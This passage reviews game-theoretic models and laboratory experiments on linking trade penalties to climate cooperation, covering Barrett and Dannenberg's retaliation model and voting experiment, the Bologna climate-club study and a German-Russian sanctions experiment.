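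The tipping point with retaliation is always more than half the number of other countries, because the term added to (N − 1)/2 is always positive. If the others split evenly, a country faces the same number of trade wars whether it joins or stays out. The two choices then differ only in the cost of contributing, so staying out gives a higher payoff and is risk-dominant in every case. In the example, a country that expects two others to join gets 8 if it joins and 11 if it stays out.

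A more damaging trade war, meaning a larger b − c, lowers the tipping point toward half of all countries, but it always stays above half. Among 100 identical countries, each would benefit from joining only if at least 50 others joined, however damaging the tariffs were. Without retaliation, a large enough penalty can bring the tipping point close to zero.

If b − c is too small, the tipping point cannot be reached. The linked game is a coordination game only when (b − c)(N − 1), the gain from having free trade rather than a trade war with everyone, exceeds α − β. Otherwise it is a prisoners' dilemma. In the example, raising c from 0 to 0.5 moves the tipping point to 5, but a country has only four potential partners.

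Barrett and Dannenberg also work out how retaliation changes each of the four games. A prisoners' dilemma remains one, and chicken becomes one. In both games, even when outsiders can't retaliate, a country gains more from free riding than from avoiding tariffs by all the others, and retaliation further reduces the loss from staying out. A coordination game either becomes a prisoners' dilemma or keeps its two equilibria with a higher tipping point.

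The cooperation game changes most. Without retaliation, if a is 2 instead of 1.5, every country joins, whatever it expects the others to do. With retaliation, a no longer matters, because no country can impose a tariff without facing one in return. The game is then the same as before, with a tipping point of 3.5.

### Promising not to retaliate

An outsider facing a tariff gets d if it does nothing and c if it retaliates. Since c is greater than d, it does better by retaliating, getting 0 instead of −0.5 per member in the example. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that a country refrains from imposing tariffs only if it believes others will do the same, and by then the treaty's members are already imposing them. In his project slides, *Coercive Trade Agreements for Climate Change*, Barrett calls the idea that countries could commit not to retaliate "implausible".

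Nordhaus proposed securing the promise through "climate amendments" to international and domestic trade law, which would allow uniform tariffs on countries outside the club and prohibit those countries from retaliating. Identical countries might well agree to this in advance, since it would lower the tipping point from 3.5 to 1 in the example and they would all prefer 14 to 9. A country that already planned to stay out would not have this reason to consent.

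Even if every country consented, some might later stay out of the treaty and retaliate anyway. The members would then need a way to punish them, but they would already have imposed their tariffs. The model has only one level of tariff, so the members would have no further penalty to threaten.

Trade law relies on retaliation. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, describes how the United States imposed tariffs on steel imports in 2002 and kept them after losing its case at the World Trade Organization. The rules then allowed the European Union to retaliate, and it drew up tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground state, less than a year before a presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

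The European Union waited for a ruling before retaliating, so governments evidently accept some legal limits on retaliation. But the law there delayed retaliation and then authorized it. Banning retaliation altogether would take away the means governments use to enforce their other trade agreements.

Retaliation also makes the members' threat less believable. If outsiders don't retaliate, a member gets *a* by penalizing an outsider and *b* by excusing it, so it has no reason to make exceptions. If they do retaliate, the member gets only *c* by penalizing an outsider, and both countries could return to *b* by dropping their tariffs on each other. The treaty therefore has to commit its members to both penalizing outsiders and contributing.

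### A threshold at the tipping point

Barrett and Dannenberg assume that countries that sign a treaty will carry it out once it is in force. They consider this a weaker assumption than Nordhaus's, because it covers only countries that chose to take part, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith. It also fits Barrett (1998), who argued that the main difficulty in international cooperation is deterring free riders, not enforcing compliance.

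The treaty has three stages. Each country first decides whether to sign. The signatories then decide together whether to contribute and impose tariffs on countries that don't. Finally, each country that didn't sign decides whether to contribute or to free ride and retaliate.

One can solve this game backward from the last stage. In the example, the tipping point of 3.5 means the treaty needs an entry-into-force threshold of four. If four countries have signed and contribute, the fifth gets 14 by contributing and 13 by holding out, so it contributes whether or not it signs. The four signatories can foresee this and go ahead. With fewer than four signatures, the treaty binds nobody, trade stays free and every country gets 9.

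As with the minimum participation clause in Barrett's 1997 article, a country loses nothing by signing if the treaty never takes effect. In this model, its payoff rises from 9 to 14 if its signature is the fourth. A country that expects fewer than three others to sign is indifferent, so "nobody signs" remains a Nash equilibrium, and Barrett and Dannenberg's conclusion that the threshold assures coordination is slightly too strong. But no country has a reason to prefer that outcome, whereas without a threshold, staying out protects a country from being left with a payoff of 2.

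In principle, a participation threshold can work without a trade penalty. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, asked why countries that expect to be tempted to free ride would bind themselves with a minimum participation clause. One answer is that the clause lets them make their contributions depend on those of others. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) proves that players who vote on the threshold will choose an efficient coalition size, and that this coalition will form.

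In the five-country example without linkage, a threshold of five would raise everyone's payoff from 9 to 14, but it would give each country a veto. If one country refused to sign, the other four could still get 12 each by lowering the threshold and contributing without the holdout, which would get 17. Expecting this, a country might well refuse. With linkage, a holdout facing four members gets 13, less than the 14 it would get by contributing, so it gains nothing by waiting for the others to give in.

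A threshold that leaves room for free riders does little without a penalty. The Kyoto Protocol's emission limits became binding only after a substantial number of countries had ratified it, and Barrett judged that this threshold had done little to change behavior.

Setting the threshold at the tipping point is safe only if the remaining countries respond as the theory predicts. Suppose that in the example four countries sign and the fifth refuses to contribute, even though it would earn more by contributing. The four members then get 11 each, still more than the 9 they would get with no treaty.

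Suppose that free trade with each partner is worth 3 instead of 1, the other value that Barrett and Dannenberg used in their experiment. The tipping point falls to 2.5 and the threshold to three. But if both outsiders refuse to join, the three members get 12 each, compared with 17 if nobody had signed. A threshold of four would protect them, since four members facing one outsider also get 17 each. So when trade is worth more, fewer members are needed to make joining worthwhile, but those members lose more if the attempt fails. Negotiators who doubt that outsiders will respond rationally might want to set the threshold higher than the tipping point requires, though the treaty would then need more signatures.

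### Identical countries and fixed trade payoffs

Barrett and Dannenberg assume that all countries are identical, so only the number of members matters. If free trade were worth more with some partners than with others, the same algebra would apply to the value of trade instead of the number of members. A country would gain by joining if avoiding trade wars with members was worth more to it than avoiding them with outsiders, by more than it would gain from free riding. A few members could then be enough to bring in a country that trades mainly with them, while another country might stay out even after most of the world had joined.

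The model also doesn't represent trade explicitly. The payoffs a, b, c and d are fixed numbers that don't depend on prices or on how many other countries impose tariffs. Their ranking has a basis in trade theory, since Bagwell and Staiger, in a handbook chapter on trade agreements, treat tariff setting as a prisoners' dilemma in four models of trade. But with fixed payoffs, the model can't include leakage, in which polluting industries move to countries without emission limits and raise emissions there. Barrett and Dannenberg expect that leakage would make partial cooperation less attractive without linkage and give the cooperating countries a stronger reason to link.

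Another simplification makes the alternative to linkage look worse than it might be. In the model, countries that don't link decide individually whether to contribute, and none does. But an ordinary agreement among three countries could last if the members responded to a withdrawal. If one left, the other two would get only 4 each by continuing to contribute and 5 each by stopping, so they would stop. The country that left would then get 5 instead of the 6 it got as a member.

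With these payoffs, such an agreement would have three members however many countries there were. Barrett and Dannenberg set it aside because agreements of this kind typically achieve very little. Three contributors would make little difference among 100 countries, but among five they would raise the total payoff from the public good from 25 to 40, out of a possible 50.

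## The 2022 experiment on linking trade to a public good

A group that tries linkage and falls short of the tipping point can end up worse off than if nobody had tried. In *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2022) tested how people handle that risk when any player can start linkage alone and when a group has to agree first. The figures below come from their 2019 working paper.

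The experiment involved 600 students at two German universities, in six treatments with twenty groups of five each. As in the Magdeburg experiment, they played with red and black cards, and the instructions did not mention trade or public goods. Students had to answer a set of control questions correctly before they could start.

Every group had to play the unlinked game for the first five rounds. The players then voted on whether to play the unlinked or the linked game, saw the result, and played five rounds of the chosen game. They did this four times, bringing the total to 25 rounds.

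### The payoffs and the three voting rules

Barrett and Dannenberg used the version of their model in which outsiders retaliate. Free trade with each partner was worth 3 tokens in the High treatments and 1 token in the Low treatments, which used the numbers from the previous section's example. The students saw only the combined payoffs from trade and the public good.

| Other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
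|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, unlinked: contribute | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| High, unlinked: keep the money | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| High, linked: contribute | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| High, linked: keep the money | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Low, unlinked: contribute | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Low, unlinked: keep the money | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Low, linked: contribute | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
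| Low, linked: keep the money | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

Each token was worth 4 cents, so an average payoff of 22 tokens per round came to €22 over 25 rounds. In both High and Low, a player earned 5 tokens more per round when everyone contributed than when nobody did.

The tipping point is 2.5 other contributors in High and 3.5 in Low. A player in the linked game who has no information about the others should contribute only if each of them is more than 62.5% likely to contribute in High, or more than 87.5% likely in Low.

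High and Low also differ in how a failed attempt affects payoffs. If three players contribute in the linked game in High, the group averages 12.8 tokens per player, well below the 17 it would get if nobody contributed. With four contributors, the average is still only 16.2. In Low, three contributors are enough to raise the average to 9.6, slightly above the 9 players get when nobody contributes.

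The three voting rules were as follows:

- **Unilateral:** the group plays the linked game if at least one player votes for it.
- **Majority:** the group plays the linked game if at least three players vote for it in High, or at least four in Low. These are the smallest numbers of contributors that make joining worthwhile for everyone else.
- **Multilateral:** the same majority is needed, and the players who voted for the linked game must then contribute in all five rounds. The outvoted players can do as they like.

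Unilateral represents countries that link on their own initiative, and Multilateral represents a treaty with an entry-into-force threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg compare Majority to a decision by the members of the UN climate convention to use tariffs, which would not legally bind any member.

A player who had committed under Multilateral could withdraw only at the next vote. Treaties often have a similar delay. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the withdrawal could not take effect until November 2020.

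### Why commitment matters

Suppose exactly three players contribute in the linked game in High. Each of them earns 12 tokens but would earn 15 by leaving. Each of the two outsiders earns 14 and would earn 17 by joining. So any player would gain 3 tokens by being the only one to switch.

If one member leaves, the other two earn 7 each and could get 16 by leaving as well, so cooperation collapses. If one outsider joins instead, the four members earn 17 each and would get only 14 by leaving. The last outsider can then raise its payoff from 13 to 22 by joining. A group that starts with three members can therefore end up in either equilibrium.

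In Low, the critical number of contributors is four. Each of the four earns 11 tokens and would earn 12 by leaving, while the one outsider earns 13 and would earn 14 by joining. Either move gains only 1 token, but if a contributor leaves, the remaining three earn 8 each and would earn 11 by leaving too.

Under Majority, when the linked game wins by a bare majority, its supporters have to guess what the others will do, because all the players choose their cards at the same time. Even a supporter who is certain that her allies will contribute should contribute in High only if she thinks each of the two outvoted players is more than 25% likely to. In Low, she should contribute only if she thinks the single outvoted player is more than 50% likely to.

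Under Multilateral, the supporters can't leave, so the outvoted players know that at least three others will contribute in High, or four in Low. In High, an outvoted player earns 17 or 22 by contributing and 14 or 13 by holding back, depending on what the other outvoted player does. In Low, an outvoted player earns 14 by contributing and 13 by holding back. Contributing earns more in every case, so an outvoted player can see that it is the better choice without having to trust anyone.

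### What happened after each vote

The next table shows how many of the twenty groups in each treatment played the linked game after each vote, with those groups' average contributions in parentheses.

| | First vote | Second vote | Third vote | Fourth vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral-High | 16 (85%) | 17 (89%) | 18 (87%) | 16 (94%) |
| Majority-High | 7 (97%) | 12 (99%) | 14 (99%) | 17 (97%) |
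| Multilateral-High | 10 (98%) | 15 (99%) | 17 (100%) | 19 (99%) |
| Unilateral-Low | 20 (58%) | 16 (69%) | 17 (63%) | 15 (72%) |
| Majority-Low | 5 (86%) | 9 (84%) | 9 (89%) | 8 (90%) |
| Multilateral-Low | 8 (100%) | 12 (97%) | 13 (98%) | 15 (100%) |

In Unilateral-High, nineteen groups tried linkage at least once. Fifteen of them coordinated very well and four failed. In Unilateral-Low, all twenty groups linked as soon as they could, but fewer than half coordinated successfully.

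Groups that linked in these first attempts contributed more but did not earn more. When the Unilateral-Low groups moved to the linked game, their contributions rose from 46% to 58%, but their average payoff fell from 11.3 to 10.8 because the trade wars cost more than the extra contributions were worth. After the first vote in Unilateral-High, the sixteen groups that linked contributed 85% of the time, compared with 37% for the four that had not linked, but both sets of groups earned 18.9.

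Groups in the Unilateral treatments rarely recovered from such a failure. In 15 of the 18 coordination failures that Barrett and Dannenberg count, the group either kept failing in the linked game or went back to the unlinked game.

The voting rule is probably part of the reason. Under Unilateral, a group could return to the unlinked game only if all five players voted for it, so one player who still had hope for linkage could keep four who wanted to leave in a game that was going badly. By the last phase, five of the Unilateral-Low groups had voted unanimously to go back, which shows how much linkage had disappointed them.

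Under Multilateral, fewer groups linked at first, but every group that ever linked, nineteen in High and fifteen in Low, was playing the linked game at the end. Some of their success follows from the rules, because the committed players alone guaranteed contributions of at least 60% in High and 80% in Low. The rest came from outvoted players, who were free to hold back but hardly ever did. This was true even in Low, where they gained only 4 cents a round by contributing and a few might have held back out of spite or carelessness.

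The Majority treatments separate the effect of commitment from the effect of the vote. With High payoffs, linked groups contributed 97% to 99% of the time even though nobody had to, almost the same as under Multilateral, so the vote seems to have been enough of a signal. With Low payoffs, they contributed only 84% to 90% of the time, and fewer groups tried linking. Eleven groups in Majority-Low linked at some point, and eight were linked at the end, compared with fifteen in Multilateral-Low (p = 0.054).

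Play in the first round of the linked game helps explain the difference. Players who voted against linkage were significantly less likely to contribute in that round, by 18 percentage points in Majority-High and 39 in Majority-Low, after controlling for how they played at the start of the session. With one holdout, a group in High can still reach the better equilibrium because its four contributors have no reason to leave, whereas in Low the other four are below the tipping point.

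In the published abstract, Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that linkage requires a majority both to agree to it and to commit to it. The evidence that commitment is needed is fairly good in the Low treatments and weaker in the High treatments. Counting linked and unlinked groups together, Multilateral-Low groups earned significantly more than Majority-Low groups after the second and fourth votes, but the difference between Multilateral-High and Majority-High groups was significant only after the third vote.

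The evidence that a majority is needed is less direct, because none of the six treatments in the working paper tested a rule under which a single player could start linkage and was then bound to contribute. Such a rule would probably do badly, since a lone committed contributor would earn only 2 tokens in a round if nobody followed. But a few players willing to take that risk might have reassured the rest.

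A bare majority was harder to find in Majority-High than in the Magdeburg experiment. Majority-High resembles B-10, the easier tipping game in that experiment, because in both games three votes out of five were enough and full contribution paid as much as in the prisoners' dilemma. But after the vote that followed the fifth round, all twenty Magdeburg groups were playing B-10, while only seven of the Majority-High groups linked.

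Majority-High has the same tipping point as B-8, the harder tipping game, which only two groups chose after five rounds. After fifteen rounds, nine groups were in B-8 and fourteen of the Majority-High groups were linked. So a high tipping point seems to deter voters by itself, and an extra cost for contributors deters them further. This comparison is rough because the experiments differed in other ways, including the stakes and the cost of failure.

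### Trying early or trying safely

Groups in Unilateral started the linked game more often mostly because they needed only one vote to do so. If each of the five players had an even chance of voting for the linked game, at least one would vote for it in 31 groups out of 32, at least three in 16, and at least four in only 6. Requiring only one vote will therefore produce more attempts even if the players are no more eager, and many of those attempts will have little support.

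A fair comparison of the rules has to include the groups that did not link. The next table gives the average payoff across all twenty groups in each treatment, whichever game they played.

| | Before voting | First vote | Second vote | Third vote | Fourth vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral-High | 19.0 | 18.9 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 20.9 |
| Majority-High | 19.2 | 19.8 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 20.9 |
| Multilateral-High | 19.2 | 20.0 | 21.0 | 21.6 | 21.5 |
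| Unilateral-Low | 11.3 | 10.8 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| Majority-Low | 11.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 11.3 |
| Multilateral-Low | 11.0 | 11.7 | 12.3 | 12.5 | 13.1 |

With Low payoffs, Multilateral groups earned significantly more than Unilateral groups after every vote, though only at the 10% level after the last three. The average difference was 1 token per round, or about 80 cents per student over the twenty rounds. Groups in Majority without commitment did no better than Unilateral groups.

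With High payoffs, Unilateral and Multilateral did not differ significantly. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that Multilateral groups took longer to start linking, and that mixed results in the linked game were still better than failing to cooperate in the unlinked one. But Multilateral was ahead after every vote in High too, so it may have had a small advantage that twenty groups per treatment were too few to detect.

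In earlier slides, Barrett presented a design with only High payoffs and mentioned that he and Dannenberg might add a Low version. With High alone, they would have found that the two main rules produced about the same payoffs. The slides also included a preliminary result that linked groups earned significantly more than unlinked groups in every phase under all three rules. In the full data, this no longer held for the first vote in Unilateral-High, and linked groups never earned significantly more in Unilateral-Low.

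Agreeing first had another advantage that is not visible in the averages. The worst-off quarter of groups earned significantly more under Multilateral than under Unilateral, in both High and Low. The lowest-earning Multilateral groups had linked late or not at all and still had free trade, whereas the lowest-earning Unilateral groups had linked and failed. Delay also had different consequences under Multilateral and Unilateral, since a Multilateral group that voted linkage down once or twice still had a good chance of adopting it later.

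In the experiment, a round of cooperation is worth the same whenever it happens, so a group that starts fifteen rounds late loses only the gains from those rounds. Waiting would do more harm if the public good were deteriorating in the meantime. For a problem that is hard to reverse, the case for trying early is stronger than it is under these payoffs. But a failed early attempt would also be worse, given how few groups recovered.

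### Groups that never voted to link

Six Multilateral groups never adopted linkage, one in High and five in Low. In theory, voting for linkage could not hurt their members, just as signing a treaty with the right threshold can't hurt a country in the model. But groups that had voted linkage down three times, and so had played the unlinked game for a long time, were unlikely to adopt it at the last vote.

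Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that naive expectations may be the cause. Suppose a player imagines that everyone else who is free to choose decides whether to contribute by tossing a coin. In the unlinked game in High, she expects two of the other four to contribute, so she can earn 21 by keeping her money. In the linked game with a bare majority, she expects her two committed allies and one of the two outvoted players to contribute, which gives her 17. In Low, the same reasoning gives 13 in the unlinked game and 12.5 in the linked one.

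Both guesses were far off. After the first vote, average contributions were between 17% and 45% in the unlinked game, depending on the treatment and phase, and close to 100% in the linked game under Multilateral.

The players' answers after the last round fit this explanation. Players whose groups had linked reported significantly different expectations of others in the two games, while those in Multilateral groups that never linked did not. But the result for groups that never linked comes from only thirty people, and the players in groups that had linked answered after seeing how the linked game turned out.

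Barrett and Dannenberg accept that the questionnaire can't show that beliefs caused the votes. *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects* provides better evidence of causation. It established, in a different game, that mistaken beliefs about other people's reactions make voters more likely to choose a bad policy.

Early cooperation also made players under Multilateral more likely to vote against linkage at the first opportunity. In High, each additional first-round contributor among the other four players raised the probability of a vote against it by about 14 percentage points. In Low, the estimate was about 8 points and only weakly significant. Similarly, players in the Magdeburg experiment who had done well in the prisoners' dilemma were slower to leave it.

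Under Unilateral, other players' first-round contributions had no significant effect on the first vote, but players who had contributed themselves were 17 to 19 points more likely to vote for linkage. Under Multilateral, the estimated effect of a player's own contribution was 12 to 13 points and not significant. The four estimates of this effect have standard errors of about 10 points, so the difference between the rules could easily be due to chance. It is therefore weak evidence that cooperative people start linkage under Unilateral and strategic people do so under Multilateral.

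CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, the European Union's final summary of the project that funded the experiment, makes the stronger claim that strategic skills matter more than cooperativeness for large-scale cooperation. The reason given is that skilled negotiators can choose rules that rely little on voluntary cooperation. The success of the Multilateral groups is consistent with this, since the rule made contributing worthwhile for selfish players too. However, the experiment didn't measure strategic skill, and the Magdeburg experimenters had found no significant link between votes and scores on a common test of strategic thinking.

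It is harder to say how the groups that never linked would have fared if they had. In his slides, Barrett explains that the experiment can test whether groups that link end up better or worse off, but that one can only make inferences about groups that don't. No treatment kept groups in the unlinked game for all 25 rounds or forced reluctant groups to leave it.

Under Multilateral, the inference is fairly safe, because commitment and a majority would have left at most two players to persuade. But these groups had no such majority, and forcing unwilling players to commit would have required a different rule. Under Unilateral-Low, reluctant groups might well have been right to stay out.

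### Limits of the design

*How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (2026), a review of 165 sources, found such experiments useful for understanding cooperation because they simplify the trade-off between individual and collective interests. In this experiment, some of the simplifications favor linkage, and at least one counts against it.

The most favorable feature is that the penalties are automatic. Anyone who contributes in the linked game restricts trade with everyone who doesn't, even if she would rather not after seeing the cards. Suppose three players contribute in High and two don't. If both sides dropped their tariffs but played the same cards, each contributor would get 18 instead of 12 and each outsider 23 instead of 14. In Low, with four contributors and one outsider, dropping the tariffs would raise each contributor's payoff from 11 to 12 and the outsider's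 from 13 to 17.

Real governments would feel that pressure from their exporters, so they might find it harder to keep up the trade war than to go on contributing.

Retaliation is also automatic, so an outsider can't decide that another trade war isn't worth it, or retaliate only against the weakest member. Casari and Tavoni (2024), in *Climate clubs in the laboratory*, gave players more choice. In their experiment, punishing others costs money, non-contributors decide whether to retaliate, and the three players in each group differ in size, so the same sanction hurts the small player most.

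In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, all the players are equal and know every payoff. Real negotiators would have to estimate the tipping point before they could write it into a treaty. If a group in Low set its threshold at three, which is one too low, each of the two outsiders would earn more by staying out (12) than by joining alone (11).

The experimenters also enforced the commitment perfectly, since the software did not let a player who had voted for linkage keep the money. The instructions for Multilateral-High made the consequences unusually clear by leaving impossible outcomes blank in the payoff table and stating what an outvoted player would earn with each card. A sole outvoted player, for example, could read that red would earn 22 tokens and black 13. This clarity may have contributed to the outvoted players' near-perfect record. Governments' advisers could do such calculations,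 but they would have to work from disputed estimates.

The rule for Unilateral, by contrast, probably makes acting alone look worse than it is. When one player votes for the linked game, everyone's contributions become linked, so the other four can't contribute without also starting a trade war against those who don't. A real country that linked on its own would change only its own trade policy, and others could still cut their emissions while trading freely with everybody else. The rule also doesn't represent a country that leads by example, because the player who forces the linked game on the group doesn't have to contribute.

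Barrett and Dannenberg guaranteed free trade in the unlinked game because cooperation on trade is comparatively easy to sustain. Barrett gives the same reason for assuming that outsiders don't fight trade wars among themselves. The guarantee means that a group can lose the gains from trade only by trying linkage. If trade relations were already bad, countries would have less to lose from a failed attempt, but the threat of restrictions would also be weaker.

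The assumption also means that, after a failure, a group that votes to return to the unlinked game gets all of its free trade back in the next round, with no lasting damage to anyone's business or to relations between the players. Barrett and Dannenberg avoid calling coordination failure a trade war because they assumed that players would cooperate on trade without linkage. They leave testing that assumption to future work.

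Finally, a single student played each "country". The same EU project compared individuals with groups, and CORDIS reports that groups were harder to influence, especially by appeals to reputation or guilt. This may matter less under Multilateral, where a selfish player has a material reason to contribute, than under Majority, where supporters have to rely on one another's good faith. But a cabinet or parliament would still have to approve the decision to link, and some of its members would lose from a trade war even if their country gained.

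## Other experiments with sanctions against non-members

In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, the payoff table triggered the trade war automatically, so players never had to decide whether to punish a free rider. Casari and Tavoni let players make that decision and had them pay to punish. They ran their experiment at the University of Bologna in late 2021 and describe it as a stress test of Nordhaus's climate club. Players who could form a club cooperated more than players who couldn't, but earned less.

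### Three unequal players

The 315 students played in groups of three for 30 rounds, always with the same partners. In each round, every player received 12 points (36 euro cents) and either kept them all or contributed them all. Each group had a Small, a Medium and a Large player. A contribution from Small gave 4 points to each of the three players, one from Medium gave 6, and one from Large gave 8. So each player got 12 if nobody contributed and 18 if everybody did.

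In three of the five treatments, contributors could punish players who kept their money. A contributor lost 1 point for each player it punished. The punished player lost 8 points if it was Small, 5 if Medium and 2 if Large, because trade sanctions usually hurt a small economy more than a large one. The next table gives a player's payoff when the other two contribute.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
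|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Keep the money, nobody punishes | 26 | 24 | 22 |
| Keep the money, one player punishes | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Keep the money, both players punish | 10 | 14 | 18 |

If the other two players punish, Small and Medium do better by contributing, but Large gets 18 whether or not it contributes. Full cooperation is still a Nash equilibrium, because Large gains nothing by leaving. But Large has no incentive to join, whereas in both of Barrett and Dannenberg's linked games the last player to join gained by doing so.

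Players who kept their money could counter-punish anyone who punished them, at the same price and with the same fines. If Small and Medium contribute and Large doesn't, the two contributors have 10 points each and Large has 22 before any punishment. If both punish Large, they have 9 each and Large has 18. If Large then counter-punishes both, Small is left with 1 point, Medium with 4 and Large with 16. The group's total has fallen from 42 to 21, below the 36 it would have had if nobody had contributed.

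In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, an outsider facing a tariff gains by retaliating. In the Bologna experiment, counter-punishment cost money and brought no return in the same round, so a selfish player would use it only to discourage later punishment. Even so, more than half of the players who kept their money counter-punished when they could (49% to 60%, depending on the treatment).

### The treaty strategy

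In two of the treatments, players could protect themselves from being the only contributor by giving money to the public good on the condition that at least one other player contributed too. In the Club treatment, players could get this protection only by choosing a "treaty strategy". Their money went in only if at least one other player also chose the treaty, and they then automatically punished anyone who had kept the money. Players could still contribute without joining the treaty and decide separately whether to punish.

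The next table shows the average results for all five treatments, each with 21 groups.

| Options besides contributing or keeping the money | Cooperation | Earnings before punishment | Earnings after punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| Conditional contribution | 41% | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Punishment and counter-punishment | 51% | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| Both of these, chosen separately | 52% | 15.1 | 13.9 |
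| Club | 56% | 15.4 | 13.7 |

The increase in cooperation from 44% to 56% was only weakly significant (p = 0.07), but the fall in earnings was significant (p = 0.03). Casari and Tavoni also report a larger gain of about 22 percentage points, which includes everyone who chose the treaty, even those who found no partner and so kept their money.

Earnings fell because the additional contributions raised them by only 0.6 points per player per round, while punishment and counter-punishment lowered them by 1.6. Players who formed a club had someone to punish in 206 of 427 cases (48%). In the rest, the whole group had contributed.

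Players planned counter-punishment much more often than they used it. In the Club treatment, 60% of the players who tried to keep their money also chose to counter-punish, but only about a quarter of these were punished. Players carried out counter-punishment in about 5% of all decisions and punishment in 16%.

Small players lost the most, with average earnings of 15.3 points per round without a club and 12.8 with one (p = 0.003). Large players' average rose from 14.3 to 14.7, and the overall averages imply that Medium players lost about 1 point. Large players did not contribute significantly less often than the others, so they don't seem to have taken advantage of being nearly immune to fines. Small players did worse because each fine took 8 points from them, whether they received it for staying out or in revenge for punishing someone else.

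The option to contribute conditionally attracted few free riders. Casari and Tavoni estimate that, in the treatment without punishment, more than four out of five of those who chose it would have contributed anyway. With this option, fewer players ended up as the only contributor, but the share of rounds in which nobody contributed rose from 30% to 43%. Results in the Club treatment, which tied conditional contribution to punishment, did not differ significantly from those in the treatment where players could choose the two separately.

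### Why the Bologna clubs did not tip

In theory, if everyone joins, a club whose members pay to punish non-members costs no more than the linkage that Barrett and Dannenberg studied. But the Bologna groups often failed to reach full cooperation, and several features of the design made it harder than under the Multilateral rule.

One difference is that outvoted players under Multilateral knew before choosing their cards that enough others were bound to contribute, whereas all players in Bologna chose at the same time. Someone in Bologna deciding whether to keep the money couldn't know whether a club would form that round, and so how large the penalty would be. The treaty strategy also lasted only one round, compared with five under Multilateral, so a club that formed in one round could fail to form in the next.

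Players could also leave the punishing to others. In the Club treatment, they contributed outside the treaty in 34% of decisions, slightly more often than they chose the treaty (31%). In more than half of those cases, they punished no one. Economists call this second-order free riding, because deterring free riders is itself a public good. In Barrett and Dannenberg's linked game, a player who contributes must take part in the penalty.

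Finally, the treaty could take effect with only two members, even if that left them worse off. Small and Medium would each end up with 9 points after punishing Large, compared with 12 if neither had contributed. Small and Large would end up with 11 each. Only Medium and Large could profit from a two-member treaty, with 13 each, and only if Small didn't retaliate.

These differences limit what the Bologna result implies for a treaty that sets its threshold at the tipping point and binds its signatories for several years. The result applies more directly to an informal club in which each member decides every year whether to penalize outsiders. Casari and Tavoni point out that even their treaty strategy was more strongly enforced than many real agreements, since the software made every member keep the promise.

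There is little sign that more time would have helped. Over the last ten rounds, cooperation fell by about 3 percentage points per round in the baseline and hardly fell in the Club treatment, although this difference was only weakly significant. Players in the Club treatment still earned about 0.7 points less per round than players in the baseline, and the gap wasn't closing.

### Sanctions between German and Russian students

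Players in another experiment could punish one another without forming a club. In *Sanctions and international interaction improve cooperation to avert climate change* (Grimalda, Belianin and colleagues, 2022), 768 students, half in Germany and half in Russia, played over the internet in groups of six. Each group was all German, all Russian, or made up of three students from each country. Students in half of the mixed groups knew that their partners in the other city were from the other country, while the instructions for the remaining mixed groups mentioned only "another city".

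The students were trying to avoid a shared loss. In each of ten rounds, each student received 60 tokens and could pay up to 50 into a common fund. If the fund reached 2,100 tokens, everyone kept the rest of their money. Otherwise, each player might lose three quarters of it. The probability of this loss fell linearly as the fund grew, from 100% when it was empty to 50% at 1,050 tokens.

If nobody paid in, each player would keep 150 of their 600 tokens. If everyone paid an equal share of a full fund, each would keep 250 for certain. The highest average payoff was about 275 tokens, which a group could reach by paying in 1,450 and accepting a 31% chance of the loss.

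But a selfish player wouldn't pay in anything. When the fund is empty, paying in a token reduces the risk by an amount worth 0.21 tokens to the player. It costs them 0.25 tokens, because a quarter of every token they keep survives the loss. Paying in is even less attractive once others have reduced the risk.

In half of the groups, each player could use the remaining 10 tokens in each round to sanction the other five, spending up to 2 on each. The damage grew faster than the spending. A target lost 1 token if the others spent 1 in total, 3 if they spent 2 (the most one player could spend), and 55 if they spent 10 (the most five players could spend together). Grimalda and colleagues chose this schedule because trade sanctions do more than proportionate harm when many countries join in. In the five-country example, by contrast, the penalty rises in proportion to the number of members.

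The next table shows how much the groups paid in on average, as a share of the 2,100 tokens needed for safety.

| | Without sanctions | With sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| All-German groups | 65% | 86% |
| All-Russian groups | 51% | 64% |
| Mixed groups, nationality known | 65% | 82% |
| Mixed groups, nationality hidden | 65% | 87% |

The increases were significant in all but the Russian groups, where the result was borderline (p = 0.07). With sanctions, Russian students contributed much more in mixed groups than in all-Russian groups, while German students contributed about as much in mixed groups as in all-German ones. Grimalda told The Revelator, an environmental news site, that this was "very surprising". He had expected the more cooperative players to reduce their contributions when others contributed less.

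Small sanctions were often enough, and players spent only 7% of the tokens available for sanctioning. Sanctioned players paid in about 4 tokens more in the next round than others did, after controlling for the treatment and the round. But players could also sanction generous partners. In all-Russian groups, the average player spent 2.2 tokens over the game on sanctioning people who had paid in at least the group's median, compared with 0.9 in all-German groups (p = 0.055). Grimalda and colleagues think this helps explain why sanctions worked less well in the all-Russian groups. A treaty that penalizes only outsiders avoids this problem, as did the rules in Bologna, which didn't allow anyone to punish a contributor.

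Grimalda and colleagues conclude that sanctions can discipline free riders without starting a spiral of retaliation. Players could see who had sanctioned them and retaliate in the next round. However, spending on sanctions jumped in the tenth and final round, when nobody could retaliate. Some players had probably held back until then because they feared revenge.

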